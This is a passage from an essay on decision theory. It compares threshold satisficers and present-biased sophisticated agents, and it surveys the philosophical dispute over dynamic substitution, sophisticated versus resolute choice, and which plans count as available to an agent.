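
Without D, the maximise-when-short agent would pay up to 20, because its alternative would be worth 35, while the indifferent-when-short agent would still pay at most 5. In general, when the agent expects to miss t, the maximise-when-short agent would pay up to the gap, and the indifferent-when-short agent would pay up to the best plan's margin over t. That margin can be zero even when the loss is large. In the problem with 500 and 50, commitment is worth exactly 50, so any fee would push it below the threshold. The indifferent-when-short agent therefore need not pay anything to raise its expected utility from 5 to 50, but the maximise-when-short agent would pay up to 45.

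The amount an agent will pay for commitment can also fall suddenly to zero. If the later self takes the 100 with probability 0.74, G is worth 49.8, and a maximise-when-short agent will pay up to 5.2 to make that choice certain. If the probability is 0.75, G is worth 50. The agent is then content without commitment and has no reason to pay, although commitment would still raise the plan's value by 5 before the fee.

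Some agents would pay even for a change that makes every outcome worse. Strotz's spendthrifts give the present extra weight, a tendency economists now call present bias. *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices* (2019) gives an example of a sophisticated agent with this bias that can finish a task in any of three periods. The agent may prefer to face a tax on finishing, even one that is the same in every period, because the tax makes its earlier selves finish only when the payoff is high. An agent that expects no self-control problems would never pay for such a tax.

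A threshold satisficer can have the same preference. If 11 is deducted from every payoff in the coin example without D, heads offers 89 or 49 and tails pays −1. The later self has to reject the 49, so the agent expects (89 − 1)/2 = 44, 9 more than without the deduction. If D were available with no deduction, a maximise-when-short agent would prefer D's 46.5.

### Bounds for agents with present bias

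Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016), in *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, proved limits on how much an agent with present bias can lose through sophisticated choice. They model a task as a network of positions joined by one-way steps, each with a cost. The agent must get from the start to a goal. At every position it multiplies the cost of the next step by b, a number greater than 1, and counts all later steps at their true cost. A sophisticated agent knows that its later selves will do the same.

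The total true cost of such an agent's route is at most b times that of the cheapest route, however large the network is. Like the proof of the satisficer's floor, the proof works backwards from the end. Suppose the bound holds at every later position. If the agent takes the first step of the cheapest route, it counts that step at b times its true cost, and its later selves incur at most b times the cost of the rest of that route, so this option seems to cost at most b times the cheapest route. The agent picks the option that seems cheapest, and no option truly costs more than it seems to, so the bound also holds at the current position.

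Kleinberg and colleagues compare the agent with an unbiased one rather than with a resolute agent that has the same bias. In their simplest example, a task costs 1 today or slightly less than b tomorrow, where b is the factor by which the agent inflates immediate costs. If b = 2 and the task costs 1.9 tomorrow, doing it today seems to cost 2, so the agent waits. A resolute agent with the same bias would also wait, because it prefers to at the start. The extra 0.9 that results from waiting is therefore due to present bias, and sophistication adds nothing to it.

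Another of their networks does separate sophisticated from resolute choice. With b = 2, one version of it works as follows:

- **First route:** the agent pays 10 now. It can then finish at once for 1, or take a free step and finish later for 1.9.
- **Second route:** the agent takes a free step now and later has to pay 21.8.

At the start, the agent wants to pay 10 and then 1, which seems to cost 21. But after it paid the 10, paying the 1 immediately would seem to cost 2, so it would postpone finishing. A sophisticated agent foresees this, so the first route seems to cost 20 + 1.9 = 21.9. It takes the second route and pays 21.8. A resolute agent pays 11, and a naive one pays 11.9.

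Kleinberg and colleagues use this network to show that sophisticated agents can do almost b times worse than naive ones. Their bound is also tight against resolute choice, since the sophisticated agent's cost in this network approaches twice the resolute agent's as the differences of 0.1 and 0.2 in the costs shrink. The sophisticated agent gives up a good first step to avoid a small later mistake, much as the satisficer gives up G. But the biased agent's later self strictly prefers to postpone, so favourable tie-breaking cannot help it.

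### Rewards instead of costs

The bound of b no longer holds when the agent collects rewards. Kleinberg and colleagues describe an agent that can stop at any of a series of positions, each with a larger reward than the last. Suppose b is 2 and the reward starts at 1 and grows by a factor of 1.9 with each step, reaching about 613 after ten steps.

One step before the end, the agent can take 323 at once. It values this at 646, which is more than 613, so it would stop there. One step earlier, it can take 170, which it values at 340. It knows that going on would lead only to 323, so it would stop there too. The same reasoning applies at every position back to the start, where the agent takes the 1.

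A resolute agent with the same bias would commit at the start to the 613. A naive agent continues until the second-to-last step and gets 323. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a naive agent always collects at least 1/b of the highest possible reward, whereas a sophisticated agent's share can shrink exponentially as the network grows.

A satisficer's share can shrink just as fast. Suppose it has to toss ten heads in a row to reach a choice between 51,200 and 50, and otherwise gets 0. Committing to the larger payoff is worth 50, while planning to take the smaller one is worth about 0.05. But under the maximise-when-short rule, its shortfall in such a problem can never exceed 50, however many tosses there are, because no payoff is more than 50 below the threshold.

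Kleinberg and colleagues also bound how much a present-biased agent would give up in advance to raise its later rewards. The bound is the gap between what the agent collects and the highest possible reward, divided by b − 1. When b is 2, the bound equals the gap, which is also the most that a maximise-when-short satisficer would give up for commitment. In the series of growing rewards, raising the last one from 613 to just over 646 is enough to make the agent continue to the end, but in other networks the agent still collects an exponentially small share of the highest possible reward.

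### When a better payoff makes the result worse

A larger reward at the goal can make a sophisticated agent give up the task. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues with b = 2, the first step takes 3 units of effort. The agent can then finish at once with 3 more units, or take a step that needs no effort and finish later with 5. It can also abandon the task at any point.

With a reward of 9, the agent would never make the last payment of 5, since that would seem to cost 10. It therefore expects to finish for 3. The whole task seems to cost 6 + 3 = 9, so the agent starts. With a reward of 10, it would be willing to pay the 5 later, so it would postpone finishing. The task then seems to cost 6 + 5 = 11, and the agent does not start. With a reward of 11, it does start.

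The satisficer's version needs only one changed payoff. If heads offered 100 or 49 in the coin example, the later self would have to take the 100, and G would be worth 55. Raising the 49 to 50 makes it acceptable. If the agent then expects to take the 50, G is worth 30, and a maximise-when-short agent chooses D instead, which lowers its expected utility by 8.5.

### Mistaken predictions

Agents can also be wrong about how strong their bias is. Kleinberg and colleagues call an agent pessimistic if it plans with a bias b′ larger than its true bias b. A pessimistic agent's cost is at most b′ times the minimum cost. An optimistic agent, which underestimates its bias even slightly, can incur a cost exponentially larger than the minimum. Kleinberg and colleagues cite evidence that most people are optimistic in this sense.

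Errors about tie-breaking have similar effects on a maximise-when-short satisficer. Suppose it always predicts that its later selves will take the acceptable option with the lowest expected utility. If they take better ones, the agent gets at least what it predicted, which is at least the floor. It may still miss the best plan by choosing D when it would have taken the 100. An agent that wrongly predicts favourable ties is no longer guaranteed the floor, as happened to the naive agent when it gave up a sure 49.

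### Later results

*Planning with Multiple Biases* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2017) added sunk-cost bias, a reluctance to give up something one has already paid for. The bound here is a difference, like the gap. The payoff of a sophisticated agent with both biases falls short of an unbiased agent's by at most (b − 1) times the cost of the cheapest route. The same bound holds for a sophisticated agent with present bias alone.

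The paper's example is a yoga class with a reward of 19. A basic gym membership costs 1, and attending the class then costs 12 in money and effort. A deluxe membership costs 4, and attending then costs 10. An unbiased agent buys the basic membership and attends, for a payoff of 6. A sophisticated agent with b = 2 and no sunk-cost bias buys neither, because it knows that attending would later seem to cost 24 or 20, more than the reward. Its payoff is 0, so the gap between the two agents is 6, and the bound on that gap is 13.

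If this agent also sees quitting as a loss of half of what it has already paid, it buys the deluxe membership, because it knows it would then rather attend than waste the 4. Its payoff is 5. The sunk-cost bias acts as a commitment here. In other networks it makes the agent worse off, because the agent can postpone high-cost work and rely on the bias to keep it from giving up. Kleinberg and colleagues show that each kind of sophisticated agent can beat the other by almost the full (b − 1) times the cheapest cost. No such limit applies to an agent that foresees its present bias but overlooks its sunk-cost bias, and its costs can grow exponentially.

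Other later papers apply the approach to different agents or problems. *Optimal Stopping with Behaviorally Biased Agents* (2021) proves tight bounds for searchers who dislike accepting an offer worse than the best they have seen. *Chunking Tasks for Present-Biased Agents* (2023) studies how a designer can divide tasks into parts to help agents that are not fully aware of their bias. In *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026), a second party changes the network so that the agent completes certain required steps. That model settles ties by a fixed order of steps, so there is no problem of predicting how they will be settled.

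Zhang (2023), in *Is a sophisticated agent always a wise one?*, gives an example in which almost every self loses. The agent continuously adjusts a control between −1 and 1 over one unit of time, and each self wants to minimise a quantity that depends on the rest of the path. The only equilibrium is to leave the control at zero, which gives every self a value of zero. Switching between 1 and −1 in ever shorter periods gives every self before the final moment a negative value, which is better. The difference is 1/32 at the start. Measured at certain times, it falls to a quarter of its previous value each time the remaining time halves. Zhang does not claim that the switching plan is the best one, so the full loss may be larger. Unlike the satisficer's game, this one has no second equilibrium that a different tie-breaking rule could select.

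## The dispute over substituting one acceptable option for another

When a satisficer later gives up a surplus that its plan needed, it is only replacing one acceptable option with another. Since 1988, philosophers have argued about whether an agent can coherently care about such an exchange beforehand but be indifferent to it when the time comes.

### Dynamic substitution

A plan is admissible if the agent's rule allows it. Dynamic substitution is the principle that an admissible plan stays admissible when we replace an option at one of its decision points with another that the agent considers equally good.

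The threshold satisficer violates this principle, because replacing 100 with 60 after heads turns an admissible plan worth 55 into an inadmissible one worth 35.

The violation does not depend on how the agent breaks ties. Suppose G offers a choice between 100 and 0 after heads. The later self has to take the 100, so G is worth 55 and the agent chooses it over D. If the 100 is changed to 60, the later self has to take the 60, and G is worth 35. Neither G nor D then reaches the threshold of 50. An agent that maximises when every option falls short chooses D. An agent that is indifferent when every option falls short could still take G, but it would have to refuse G if the alternative were a sure 50.

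In this version the 100 and the 60 are never offered together, so no tie arises. A maximise-when-short agent also loses nothing by violating dynamic substitution, because it gets the best available plan both before the replacement (55) and after it (46.5). The loss in the coin example occurs only when both payoffs are offered together. So if violating dynamic substitution is a fault in itself, it must be for some reason other than the loss.

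An expected utility maximiser never violates the principle, because options that tie for it have the same expected utility.

### Seidenfeld's argument

The dispute began as an argument about which part of expected utility theory to give up. Many people's choices conflict with the theory, and some decision theorists wanted to weaken it to allow for these choices. The *Editors' Note* to a 1988 discussion in the journal *Economics and Philosophy* describes two main proposals. One was to drop the independence axiom, and the other was to weaken ordering, the requirement that an agent rank all its options completely and transitively.

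Seidenfeld (1988) argued for weakening ordering in *Decision Theory Without “Independence” or Without “Ordering”*. He claimed that an agent that keeps ordering but violates independence becomes incoherent in a series of choices, and that Isaac Levi's theory, which weakens ordering, avoids this. McClennen preferred to give up independence, and Hammond opposed weakening expected utility theory at all.

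Rabinowicz (1995), in *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article on the dispute, illustrates the incoherence with an agent that has Allais preferences. It prefers a sure $1 million to a 10/11 chance of $5 million, but prefers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. It has two options, and each leads to a draw that it has an 11 per cent chance of winning:

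- **Free option:** if the agent wins the draw, it chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million.
- **Paid option:** the agent pays a small fee. If it wins the draw, it chooses between a 10/11 chance of $5 million and nothing.

A sophisticated agent foresees that it would take the sure million under the free option, so that option amounts to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. The paid option amounts to a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, less the fee. The agent prefers the paid option, so it pays the fee.

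The gamble in the paid option can be replaced with a sure sum that the agent values equally. Rabinowicz suggests $600,000 or $700,000. The paid option then offers only an 11 per cent chance of that sum, so the agent switches to the free option. Replacing one option with an equally good one therefore makes the plan of paying the fee inadmissible.

Seidenfeld's argument, as Rabinowicz presents it, comes to this:

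1. A coherent agent respects dynamic substitution.
2. A sophisticated agent that keeps ordering but violates independence will violate dynamic substitution in some decision problem.
3. Backward induction is not to blame for this, so the fault lies in the violation of independence.

The second premise is true of the threshold satisficer, as replacing 100 with 60 shows, so a defender of the satisficer has to reject the first premise.

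The agent that pays the fee is also certain to regret its choice at some point, a problem Rabinowicz distinguishes from Seidenfeld's objection. If it loses the draw, it has wasted the fee. If it wins, both its options are worse than the two it could have had for free. McClennen replied that the regret need not last, because the agent may go on to win the $5 million.

A maximise-when-short satisficer that takes D has such regrets only if the coin lands tails, when it gets 9 and would rather have had G's 10. If the coin lands heads, it gets 84, which it finds as acceptable as the 100 it missed.

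### McClennen's reply

McClennen objected that dynamic substitution begs the question. It closely resembles a more familiar principle about lotteries, which says that replacing an outcome with an equally good one does not affect whether the lottery is admissible. Anyone who violates independence in the way Seidenfeld has in mind already rejects the principle about lotteries, so they have no evident reason to accept a similar principle about decision points.

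The coin example supports McClennen. Each of G's two plans has the same expected utility as its matching lottery, one with outcomes of 100 or 10 and the other with outcomes of 60 or 10, so anyone who can accept the difference between the lotteries can accept it between the plans.

Suppose an agent values a plan by the lottery it leads to, and holds A and B equally good but strictly prefers a mixture of A and C to the matching mixture of B and C. It can choose either the mixture of A and C or an option that leads by chance either to C or to a decision point where A is the only option worth taking. The second option is admissible because it leads to the same lottery as the first. If B replaces A at the decision point, the second option becomes inadmissible because it now leads to the mixture of B and C. An agent that always respects dynamic substitution therefore cannot have a tie that turns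 into a strict preference when the tied options are mixed with a third.

McClennen's objection shows that dynamic substitution needs support that does not come from independence. It does not refute Seidenfeld's argument, because the premises of any valid argument together contain its conclusion, and such an argument can still persuade people who have separate grounds for the premises.

### Seidenfeld's proof

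In a rejoinder in the same issue, Seidenfeld (1988) tried to provide that support. His proof derives dynamic substitution from two conditions that a sophisticated agent might be expected to meet:

- **Ordering:** the agent's choices from different sets of plans all rest on one fixed ranking of plans.
- **Dynamic feasibility:** the agent can count on carrying out a plan only if backward induction approves its later steps.

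The proof also assumes that the agent's values are stable, so that options it holds equally good at one time remain equally good at others. Rabinowicz quotes the proof, which has four steps:

1. Take two plans that differ at only one decision point, where they select options that the agent holds equally good. Let the agent choose at the start between these plans and a third that it ranks below both. Since it may take either option at the decision point, dynamic feasibility makes both plans admissible at the start. The third plan is not.
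2. By ordering, two plans that are admissible in the same choice are tied.
3. Ties are transitive, so the plans remain tied after further replacements at other decision points.
4. By ordering, if one of two tied plans is admissible, so is the other. This gives dynamic substitution.

The proof fails at step 1 in the coin example if the third plan is a sure 20. After heads, a maximise-when-short agent may take either the 100 or the 60, so step 1 implies that both G followed by 100 and G followed by 60 are admissible at the start. But only G followed by 100 has an expected value of at least 50, so the agent must reject G followed by 60.

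The proof does not work for an indifferent-when-short agent, because it requires a third plan that ranks below G followed by 60. G followed by 60 is worth 35, and this agent ranks all plans worth less than 50 equally, so no plan ranks below it.

Rabinowicz uses the Allais agent to reject step 1 for the same reason. If the agent wins the draw, it may take either the gamble on $5 million or the sure sum it values equally. But before the draw, it strictly prefers the plan to gamble, so only that plan is admissible.

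### Three ways of treating a tie

Rabinowicz then asks whether a different account of ties could save step 1. He considers three accounts, and none of them rescues the proof.

The agent could consider a separate version of the problem for each tied option, and assume in each that it will take that option. This makes sense if the agent sticks to a plan as long as it has no positive reason to abandon it. Both plans in the coin example are then feasible, with values of 55 and 35, but only the one worth 55 is admissible, so step 1 fails. Rabinowicz notes that Seidenfeld does not seem to accept the assumption behind this approach.

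Having no reason to deviate may not guarantee that the agent will follow its plan. The agent could then regard each tied option as equally likely. In that case neither plan is feasible, because the agent cannot count on completing either. At the start, it can only decide to choose G and take one payoff or the other after heads, which is worth 45. A plan must be feasible to be admissible, so step 1 fails again.

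Rabinowicz's third account weakens the feasibility requirement, counting a plan as feasible if the agent might carry it out. It would be odd to value such a plan as if the agent were certain to complete it, so Rabinowicz uses the expected value of starting it, which includes the chance that the agent will deviate. If the agent is equally likely to complete the plan or deviate from it, starting either plan in the coin example is worth 45. Both plans are then admissible against a sure 20, and step 1 holds.

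Ordering then becomes implausible, because a plan's value depends on which other options are present. Removing the 60 raises the value of the plan to take the 100 from 45 to 55, while removing the 100 lowers the value of the plan to take the 60 to 35.

To see the effect on substitution, replace the sure 20 with a sure 40:

| Payoffs available after heads | Value of starting G | Choice between G and a sure 40 |
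|---|---|---|
| 100 or 60 | 45 | G |
| 100 only | 55 | G |
| 60 only | 35 | the sure 40 |

A maximise-when-short agent would accept a plan to take either payoff while both are present, but once only one is present, it matters which one. Rabinowicz makes the same change to the Allais problem and concludes that we should give up dynamic substitution.

One could defend ordering by applying it to the lotteries the agent actually expects, which do not depend on context in this way, but dynamic substitution still does not follow. When both payoffs are present, both plans lead to the same lottery of 100, 60 and 10, so we cannot infer anything from their tie about plans that are certain to end in 100 or in 60.

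### Whether the tie is stable

Rabinowicz published his criticism in English in 1997, and he and Seidenfeld continued the exchange in three short papers in 2000. In his first reply, Seidenfeld considered a preference with the same structure as the satisficer's. Two lotteries, a and b, tie, but a half-and-half mixture of b with a third lottery, f, is strictly better than the same mixture of a with f. In the coin example, a is the sure 60, b is the sure 100 and f is the 10.

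Seidenfeld argued that if an agent with such a preference uses backward induction, it must stop being indifferent between a and b at certain decision points. This would answer Rabinowicz, because the proof assumed stable values, so an agent whose values change in this way would not be a counterexample.

The argument depends on tie-break rules, which Seidenfeld says are necessary for revealing indifference even in a single choice. An agent that takes the 100 may prefer it, or may be indifferent and have chosen arbitrarily. One way to tell is to give the agent a rule, such as taking whichever payoff is listed first, and then reverse the list. An indifferent agent will follow the rule both times.

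For the coin example, we can reconstruct an argument of this kind as follows:

1. In a single choice between 100 and 60, the satisficer will follow any tie-break rule.
2. Before the toss, it wants its later self to use only rules that select the 100.
3. If backward induction selects G followed by 100, the agent will take the 100 after heads whatever rule it would have followed in a single choice.
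4. Its behaviour at that point is therefore that of an agent that prefers the 100, so its indifference has not lasted.

The first two steps follow from the threshold rule. The third holds only if the later self breaks ties in the earlier self's favour. A satisficer that would follow any rule after heads remains indifferent, but as a result it cannot count on getting the 55.

The fourth step treats a settled habit of taking the 100 as a preference for it. But the agent would take either payoff if it faced the same choice without a plan. It could be following its plan because its threshold gives it no reason not to. An observer who saw only the choice after G and heads could not tell this agent from one that prefers the 100, but also seeing it choose without a plan would reveal the difference.

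Rabinowicz (2000), in *Preference stability and substitution of indifferents*, replied by clarifying what it means for preferences to be stable. In the coin example, stability could impose either of two requirements. The weaker is that the agent ranks 100 and 60 after heads as it ranked them beforehand on the supposition of heads. The satisficer meets it because it applies the same threshold to the same two payoffs. The stronger, which the satisficer fails, is that the agent's ranking of the payoffs after heads matches its earlier ranking of the plans that contain them.

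If the proof assumes the stronger kind of stability, it covers only agents whose ranking of plans already matches their ranking of the options within them, a match that independence was supposed to secure. If it assumes the weaker kind, the satisficer is stable and the counterexample to step 1 stands.

### Called-off acts

Seidenfeld (2000), in *The Independence Postulate, Hypothetical and Called-off Acts*, separates the assumptions that connect an agent's present preferences with its later ones. He distinguishes three kinds of act. In terms of the coin example, they are:

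- **Called-off act:** it pays 100 (or 60) on heads, and on tails the agent gets 10 instead.
- **Constant act:** it pays 100 (or 60) however the coin lands.
- **Hypothetical act:** it pays 100 (or 60), and the agent considers it on the supposition that the coin lands heads.

Three assumptions connect the agent's preferences between these acts. The table applies them to the satisficer.

| Assumption | What it connects | Does the satisficer meet it? |
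|---|---|---|
| Independence | present preferences between called-off acts and between constant acts | No: 55 beats 35, but 100 ties with 60 |
| The coin itself has no value to the agent | present preferences between constant acts and between hypothetical acts | Yes: 100 ties with 60 both times |
| Stability over time | present preferences between hypothetical acts and later preferences between constant acts | Yes: 100 still ties with 60 after heads |

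Seidenfeld describes the weaker kind of stability here, so he no longer needs to claim that the satisficer's tie ceases to hold. He argues that if independence fails while the other assumptions hold, we can construct two called-off acts that are both admissible in the same sequential decision, although the agent strictly prefers one to the other. He regards this as an inconsistency.

Option G alone contains such a pair. The satisficer is permitted to take each step of either of G's two plans when it reaches that step, but before the toss it strictly prefers the plan that ends with 100.

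Whether this is an inconsistency depends on what "admissible" means. If a plan is admissible whenever each of its steps is permissible at the time, both plans qualify and Seidenfeld is right that one is strictly better. But if the agent judges the whole plan at the start, G followed by 60 was never admissible. The same disagreement arises over step 1 of the proof, where Seidenfeld inferred which plans are admissible now from which options are permissible later.

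### Two readings of indifference

The two sides also need different accounts of what it means to hold two options equally good. Seidenfeld's principle needs the options to be equal in every context, so that either can replace the other anywhere, including inside a larger plan. McClennen and Rabinowicz need only the weaker reading, on which the agent has no reason to choose one over the other when that choice is all that remains to be decided.

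If indifference means equality in every context, the satisficer is not indifferent between 100 and 60, because swapping them makes a difference when they are mixed with 10. The swap therefore doesn't substitute equals, so the satisficer doesn't violate dynamic substitution. The satisficer would respect the principle if we replaced the 100 with an even chance of 200 or 0, because the expected utility would still be 100 and G would still be worth 55.

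On the weaker reading, the satisficer is indifferent and does violate dynamic substitution, but the principle is then hard to justify. An agent with no reason to choose between 100 and 60 when both exceed its threshold may still have a reason to choose 100 when it has to make up for a possible 10.

Seidenfeld could reply that an agent whose ties depend on context has no fixed ranking. But the satisficer does have one, because the maximise-when-short rule ranks every complete prospect by min(E[U], t) both before and after the toss. The rank of a mixture, however, depends on more than the ranks of its parts.

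The threshold rule specifies only which options the agent may choose, not how it compares them. A comment under *Invulnerable incomplete preferences*, a post about agents that cannot rank all their options, uses "permissible" both for prospects between which the agent is indifferent and for prospects between which it has a preferential gap. Incommensurable options, like Abraham's, leave such a gap. The philosophy paper *Hard Choices Made Harder* gives the example of someone torn between law school and a PhD in philosophy, who values the money and security of a legal career and the intellectual satisfaction of an academic one.

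The satisficer's acceptable options all tie with one another. If it instead had a preferential gap between 100 and 60, dynamic substitution would not apply, because it concerns options that the agent holds equally good. Gustafsson's argument for independence rules out gaps only by assuming completeness, and he notes that sequential dominance arguments seem unable to show that rationality requires completeness. But describing the satisficer as having such a gap would be artificial. The person torn between careers would presumably prefer a better-paid legal career to a worse-paid one, other things being equal, whereas the satisficer does not prefer 61 to 60.

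An agent that is indifferent between two options may still care how it chooses between them. In *Risk-Taking and Tie-Breaking*, Doody considers risk-weighted expected utility theory, which allows an agent to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Under this theory, a risk-averse agent often prefers taking one of two tied options to tossing a coin between them. After heads, the satisficer does not object to tossing a coin between 100 and 60, because the toss is worth 80. But before the first toss, it objects to a plan to settle the later choice this way, because that plan makes G worth only 45.

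### What the agent's ranking leaves open

The later paper *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?* (2010) defends Seidenfeld's argument on different grounds. It compares cumulative prospect theory, which relaxes independence, with Levi's theory, which relaxes at least ordering. It argues that critics have misidentified the central issue, which is how to model an agent's future choices between branches the agent considers equally good. According to the paper, Seidenfeld's argument is much more persuasive when understood this way, though the paper also considers how one might resist it.

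The coin example shows why this is a harder problem for the satisficer than the violation of dynamic substitution. A maximiser can ignore its ties, but the satisficer must predict which payoff it will take before it can value G. Its ranking gives it no basis for that prediction. If it treats the tie as an unknown chance, as Seidenfeld does, it can assign G only a range of values.

The satisficer can still plan if it knows its own habits, just as it knows the coin's probabilities. Its ranking is then consistent, but the satisficer also needs a tie-breaking rule that the ranking doesn't supply, and some rules won't work.

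Suppose the agent wants a rule that always serves the earlier self and depends only on what can still happen, as separability requires. Take any two different payoffs of at least 50, say 61 and 60, and suppose the agent chooses between them if a fair coin lands heads and gets 39 if it lands tails. The plan to take 61 is worth 50, which meets the earlier self's threshold, but the plan to take 60 is worth only 49.5, so the rule has to select 61. The same argument applies to every such pair if tails pays 100 minus the larger payoff. The rule must therefore always select the higher payoff, as a maximiser would. An agent that wants to settle for less when its plan would still meet the threshold has to let its tie-breaking depend on the plan it made or on the payoffs it has already missed.

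## Whether the better plan was available to the agent

A sophisticated satisficer that takes D can deny that it passed up anything better. It expected that if it chose G and the coin landed heads, it would take the 60, so choosing G would have led to the plan worth 35. The decision tree also contains a plan worth 55. On this defence, however, a plan that the later self will not carry out is not an option, so D was the best choice available.

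### The sophisticated chooser's defence

Rabinowicz offers this defence of the agent with Allais preferences that pays a fee because it foresees its own later choice. In this version of the problem, the fee buys a 10 per cent chance of $5 million with no further choice. The agent could have had the same chance for free by planning to turn down the sure $1 million if it won the draw, but it knows it would take the million. Whatever happens, it ends up poorer by the fee than it would have been under the free plan.

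The agent can reply that dominance matters only if it could have carried out the dominating plan, and that nobody has reason to regret missing a plan they could not have followed. Someone could follow the free plan by handing it to a loyal assistant or a robot, but this agent has to make the second choice itself.

Critics can answer that only the agent's own later choice prevents it from getting the 100. In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates unavailable options with baseball tickets. Paying with a dollar-off coupon is better than paying full price wherever one sits, but a fan without a coupon does nothing wrong by paying full price. The satisficer is more like a fan who has a coupon but expects not to use it.

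*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) describes the wider debate as a stalemate. (Its title refers to separability across states of the world, which is close to the independence axiom and differs from separability over time.) To show that violating independence is irrational, an argument must establish both that agents who violate it will choose badly over time and that choosing this way is irrational. Some critics accept the first claim but reject the second, arguing that nothing better was available to the agents. Others, including McClennen, agree that such choices would be irrational but deny that the agents have to make them, because the agents could be resolute.

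### Briggs and Buchak on risk-weighted utility

Rachael Briggs and Buchak disagreed about availability while debating risk-weighted expected utility, the theory Buchak defended in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). The theory lets an agent give extra weight to what happens in worse states. To value a lottery, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome. For each step up to a better outcome, the agent adds the gain in utility multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. Rhoda, the agent Briggs and Buchak discuss, uses r(p) = p², so she values an even chance of 100 or 0 at 25 instead of 50.

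Briggs's problem uses two of Allais's lotteries. Suppose that $5 million has a utility of 200, $1 million has 100 and nothing has 0. The safe lottery pays $1 million for certain, so it is worth 100. The risky one offers a 10 per cent chance of $5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $1 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. Rhoda values it at 0.99² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = 99.01, so she prefers the safe lottery.

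Before she chooses, Rhoda can accept an offer of a small bonus, say 0.5 units of utility, together with information about whether she is in the 89 per cent of cases where both lotteries pay $1 million. If she is not, the risky lottery becomes a 10/11 chance of $5 million. She values that at about 165, so she will take it over the sure million. A sophisticated Rhoda therefore expects that if she accepts the offer, she will end up with the risky lottery plus the bonus, worth 99.51. She refuses the offer and takes the safe lottery, worth 100. If she had accepted the offer and still taken the safe lottery, she would have had 100.5 in every state.

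Briggs argued that this better strategy was available to Rhoda because she could have taken every step in it. On this view, a strategy can be available even if the agent can never choose all of it at once. Buchak agrees that it is irrational to choose a strategy when an available one dominates it, but holds that a sophisticated chooser's options are only what she can choose at a particular time. Rhoda can first accept or refuse the information, and later she can take one lottery or the other. She can't choose the whole sequence at any one time.

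Buchak bases this restriction on the time-slice view of agents, which treats a person as a series of momentary agents that each choose by their own preferences. The present self can influence later selves only as it could influence other people, for example by changing their payoffs, removing their options or encouraging them to care about its wishes. This view supports sophisticated choice and makes the better strategy unavailable.

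On the holistic view, the agent is the person who exists throughout the series of choices and can choose a whole strategy, which makes the better strategy available. But it is hard to see why such a person should treat their own later choices as fixed, so this view supports resolute choice. Buchak claims only that we have no reason to combine sophisticated choice with Briggs's account of availability, and does not decide between the two views.

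Buchak also treats Rhoda before and after she receives the information as two players in a game. Backward induction leads them to the safe lottery without the bonus, though both would prefer it with the bonus. On the standard view of such games, neither player is irrational, because each does the best she can given what the other will do. A minority of theorists call such results irrational, but they typically think that the players can agree on a joint plan and each do their part, which amounts to resolute choice.

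Buchak concedes that someone who accepts risk-weighted utility has to give up either sophisticated choice or the idea that a series of choices, and not just a single choice, can be irrational.

### What carries over to a threshold agent

Buchak's point about options applies to the coin example. The agent can choose G or D before the toss, and 100 or 60 after heads, but it can never choose "G, then 100" in a single choice.

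The rest of the defence fits the satisficer less well. On Buchak's time-slice view, each self's preferences fully determine its choices. Rhoda's later self takes the risky lottery because she values it at 165 rather than 100, so her earlier self can treat that choice as settled. The satisficer's later self finds both payoffs acceptable, and only its way of breaking ties can rule out the payoff of 100. So when the satisficer claims that the plan worth 55 was unavailable, it relies on a tie-breaking habit that its preferences do not require.

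In the game between the selves, backward induction gives a single result for Rhoda, but the satisficer's game has a second equilibrium in which the agent gets the plan worth 55. Neither of the satisficer's selves makes a mistake in the equilibrium with D, however, so Buchak's argument that nobody has acted irrationally still applies.

If the coin lands heads after the agent has chosen D, the later self finds 84 as acceptable as 100, so it has no complaint. Buchak calls Rhoda's result sub-optimal because both of her selves strictly prefer another result. The satisficer's result is not sub-optimal in this sense, although D yields less than the better plan whether the coin lands heads or tails.

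One indirect influence Buchak mentions is cultivating a desire to honour past wishes. Rhoda's desire would have to outweigh a difference of about 65 units. If the satisficer's desire worked as a secondary aim, it would have nothing to outweigh, so even a very weak desire would be enough.

### The case for resoluteness

McClennen and the economist Mark Machina both object that sophisticated choice is purely forward-looking. As Rabinowicz describes their criticism, nothing that has already happened affects the sophisticated agent's preferences at any decision point. If the agent gives up separability, it can follow the plan it ranked highest at the start, so it has no need to refuse information or pay to have an option removed.

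McClennen gives authority to the agent's initial evaluation. In Lotito's account, the resolute agent foresees that its later evaluation could prevent it from following the best plan, so it resolves to act on its initial evaluation.

Machina's argument concerns risks that the agent has already run. After heads, the agent can no longer get the 10 that G would have paid on tails, and a separable agent treats that payoff as irrelevant. Machina instead thinks of such a risk as "consumed". An agent that violates independence cares about the whole lottery it has been through, so it should consider all of it when it chooses again. After heads, the satisficer would then consider each payoff together with the 10 it might have received. It would compare 55 with 35, as it did before the toss, and find the 60 unacceptable.

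Lotito regards the two models as substantially equivalent, but they can differ for a threshold agent because more than one plan may be acceptable. Suppose the agent can choose between 60 and 40 whichever way a fair coin lands, and it plans to take 60 either way. McClennen's agent follows this plan, so its expected utility is 60.

After heads, Machina's agent might count the 60 it planned to take on tails as part of the risk it has run. Taking the 40 then gives (40 + 60)/2 = 50, which is acceptable. But after tails, it could reason the same way and take the 40 again, so its expected utility before the toss would be only 40. To avoid this, the later self has to count what the agent would really have done if the coin had landed the other way, which may differ from what it planned.

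### Whether the later self has a reason to keep the plan

A common objection to resoluteness is that a later self has no reason to honour a past plan. Buchak cites the philosopher David Gauthier, who held that we should always take other people's concerns seriously, but our own past concerns can stop mattering once we no longer share them. Gauthier still recommended resolute choice when sophisticated choice would be sub-optimal.

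*Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* makes the objection more precise by asking which of an agent's attitudes define its ends. Its example is Frieda, who has the same Allais preferences as Rabinowicz's agent. Before the draw, she prefers the plan to gamble on the $5 million, but once she has got through, she prefers the sure million. The paper considers two standards for judging her later choice:

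- **Open prospects:** her ends depend on her preferences among the prospects still open to her, so she should take the sure million.
- **Initial prospects:** her ends depend on her present preferences among the prospects that were open at the start, so she should gamble.

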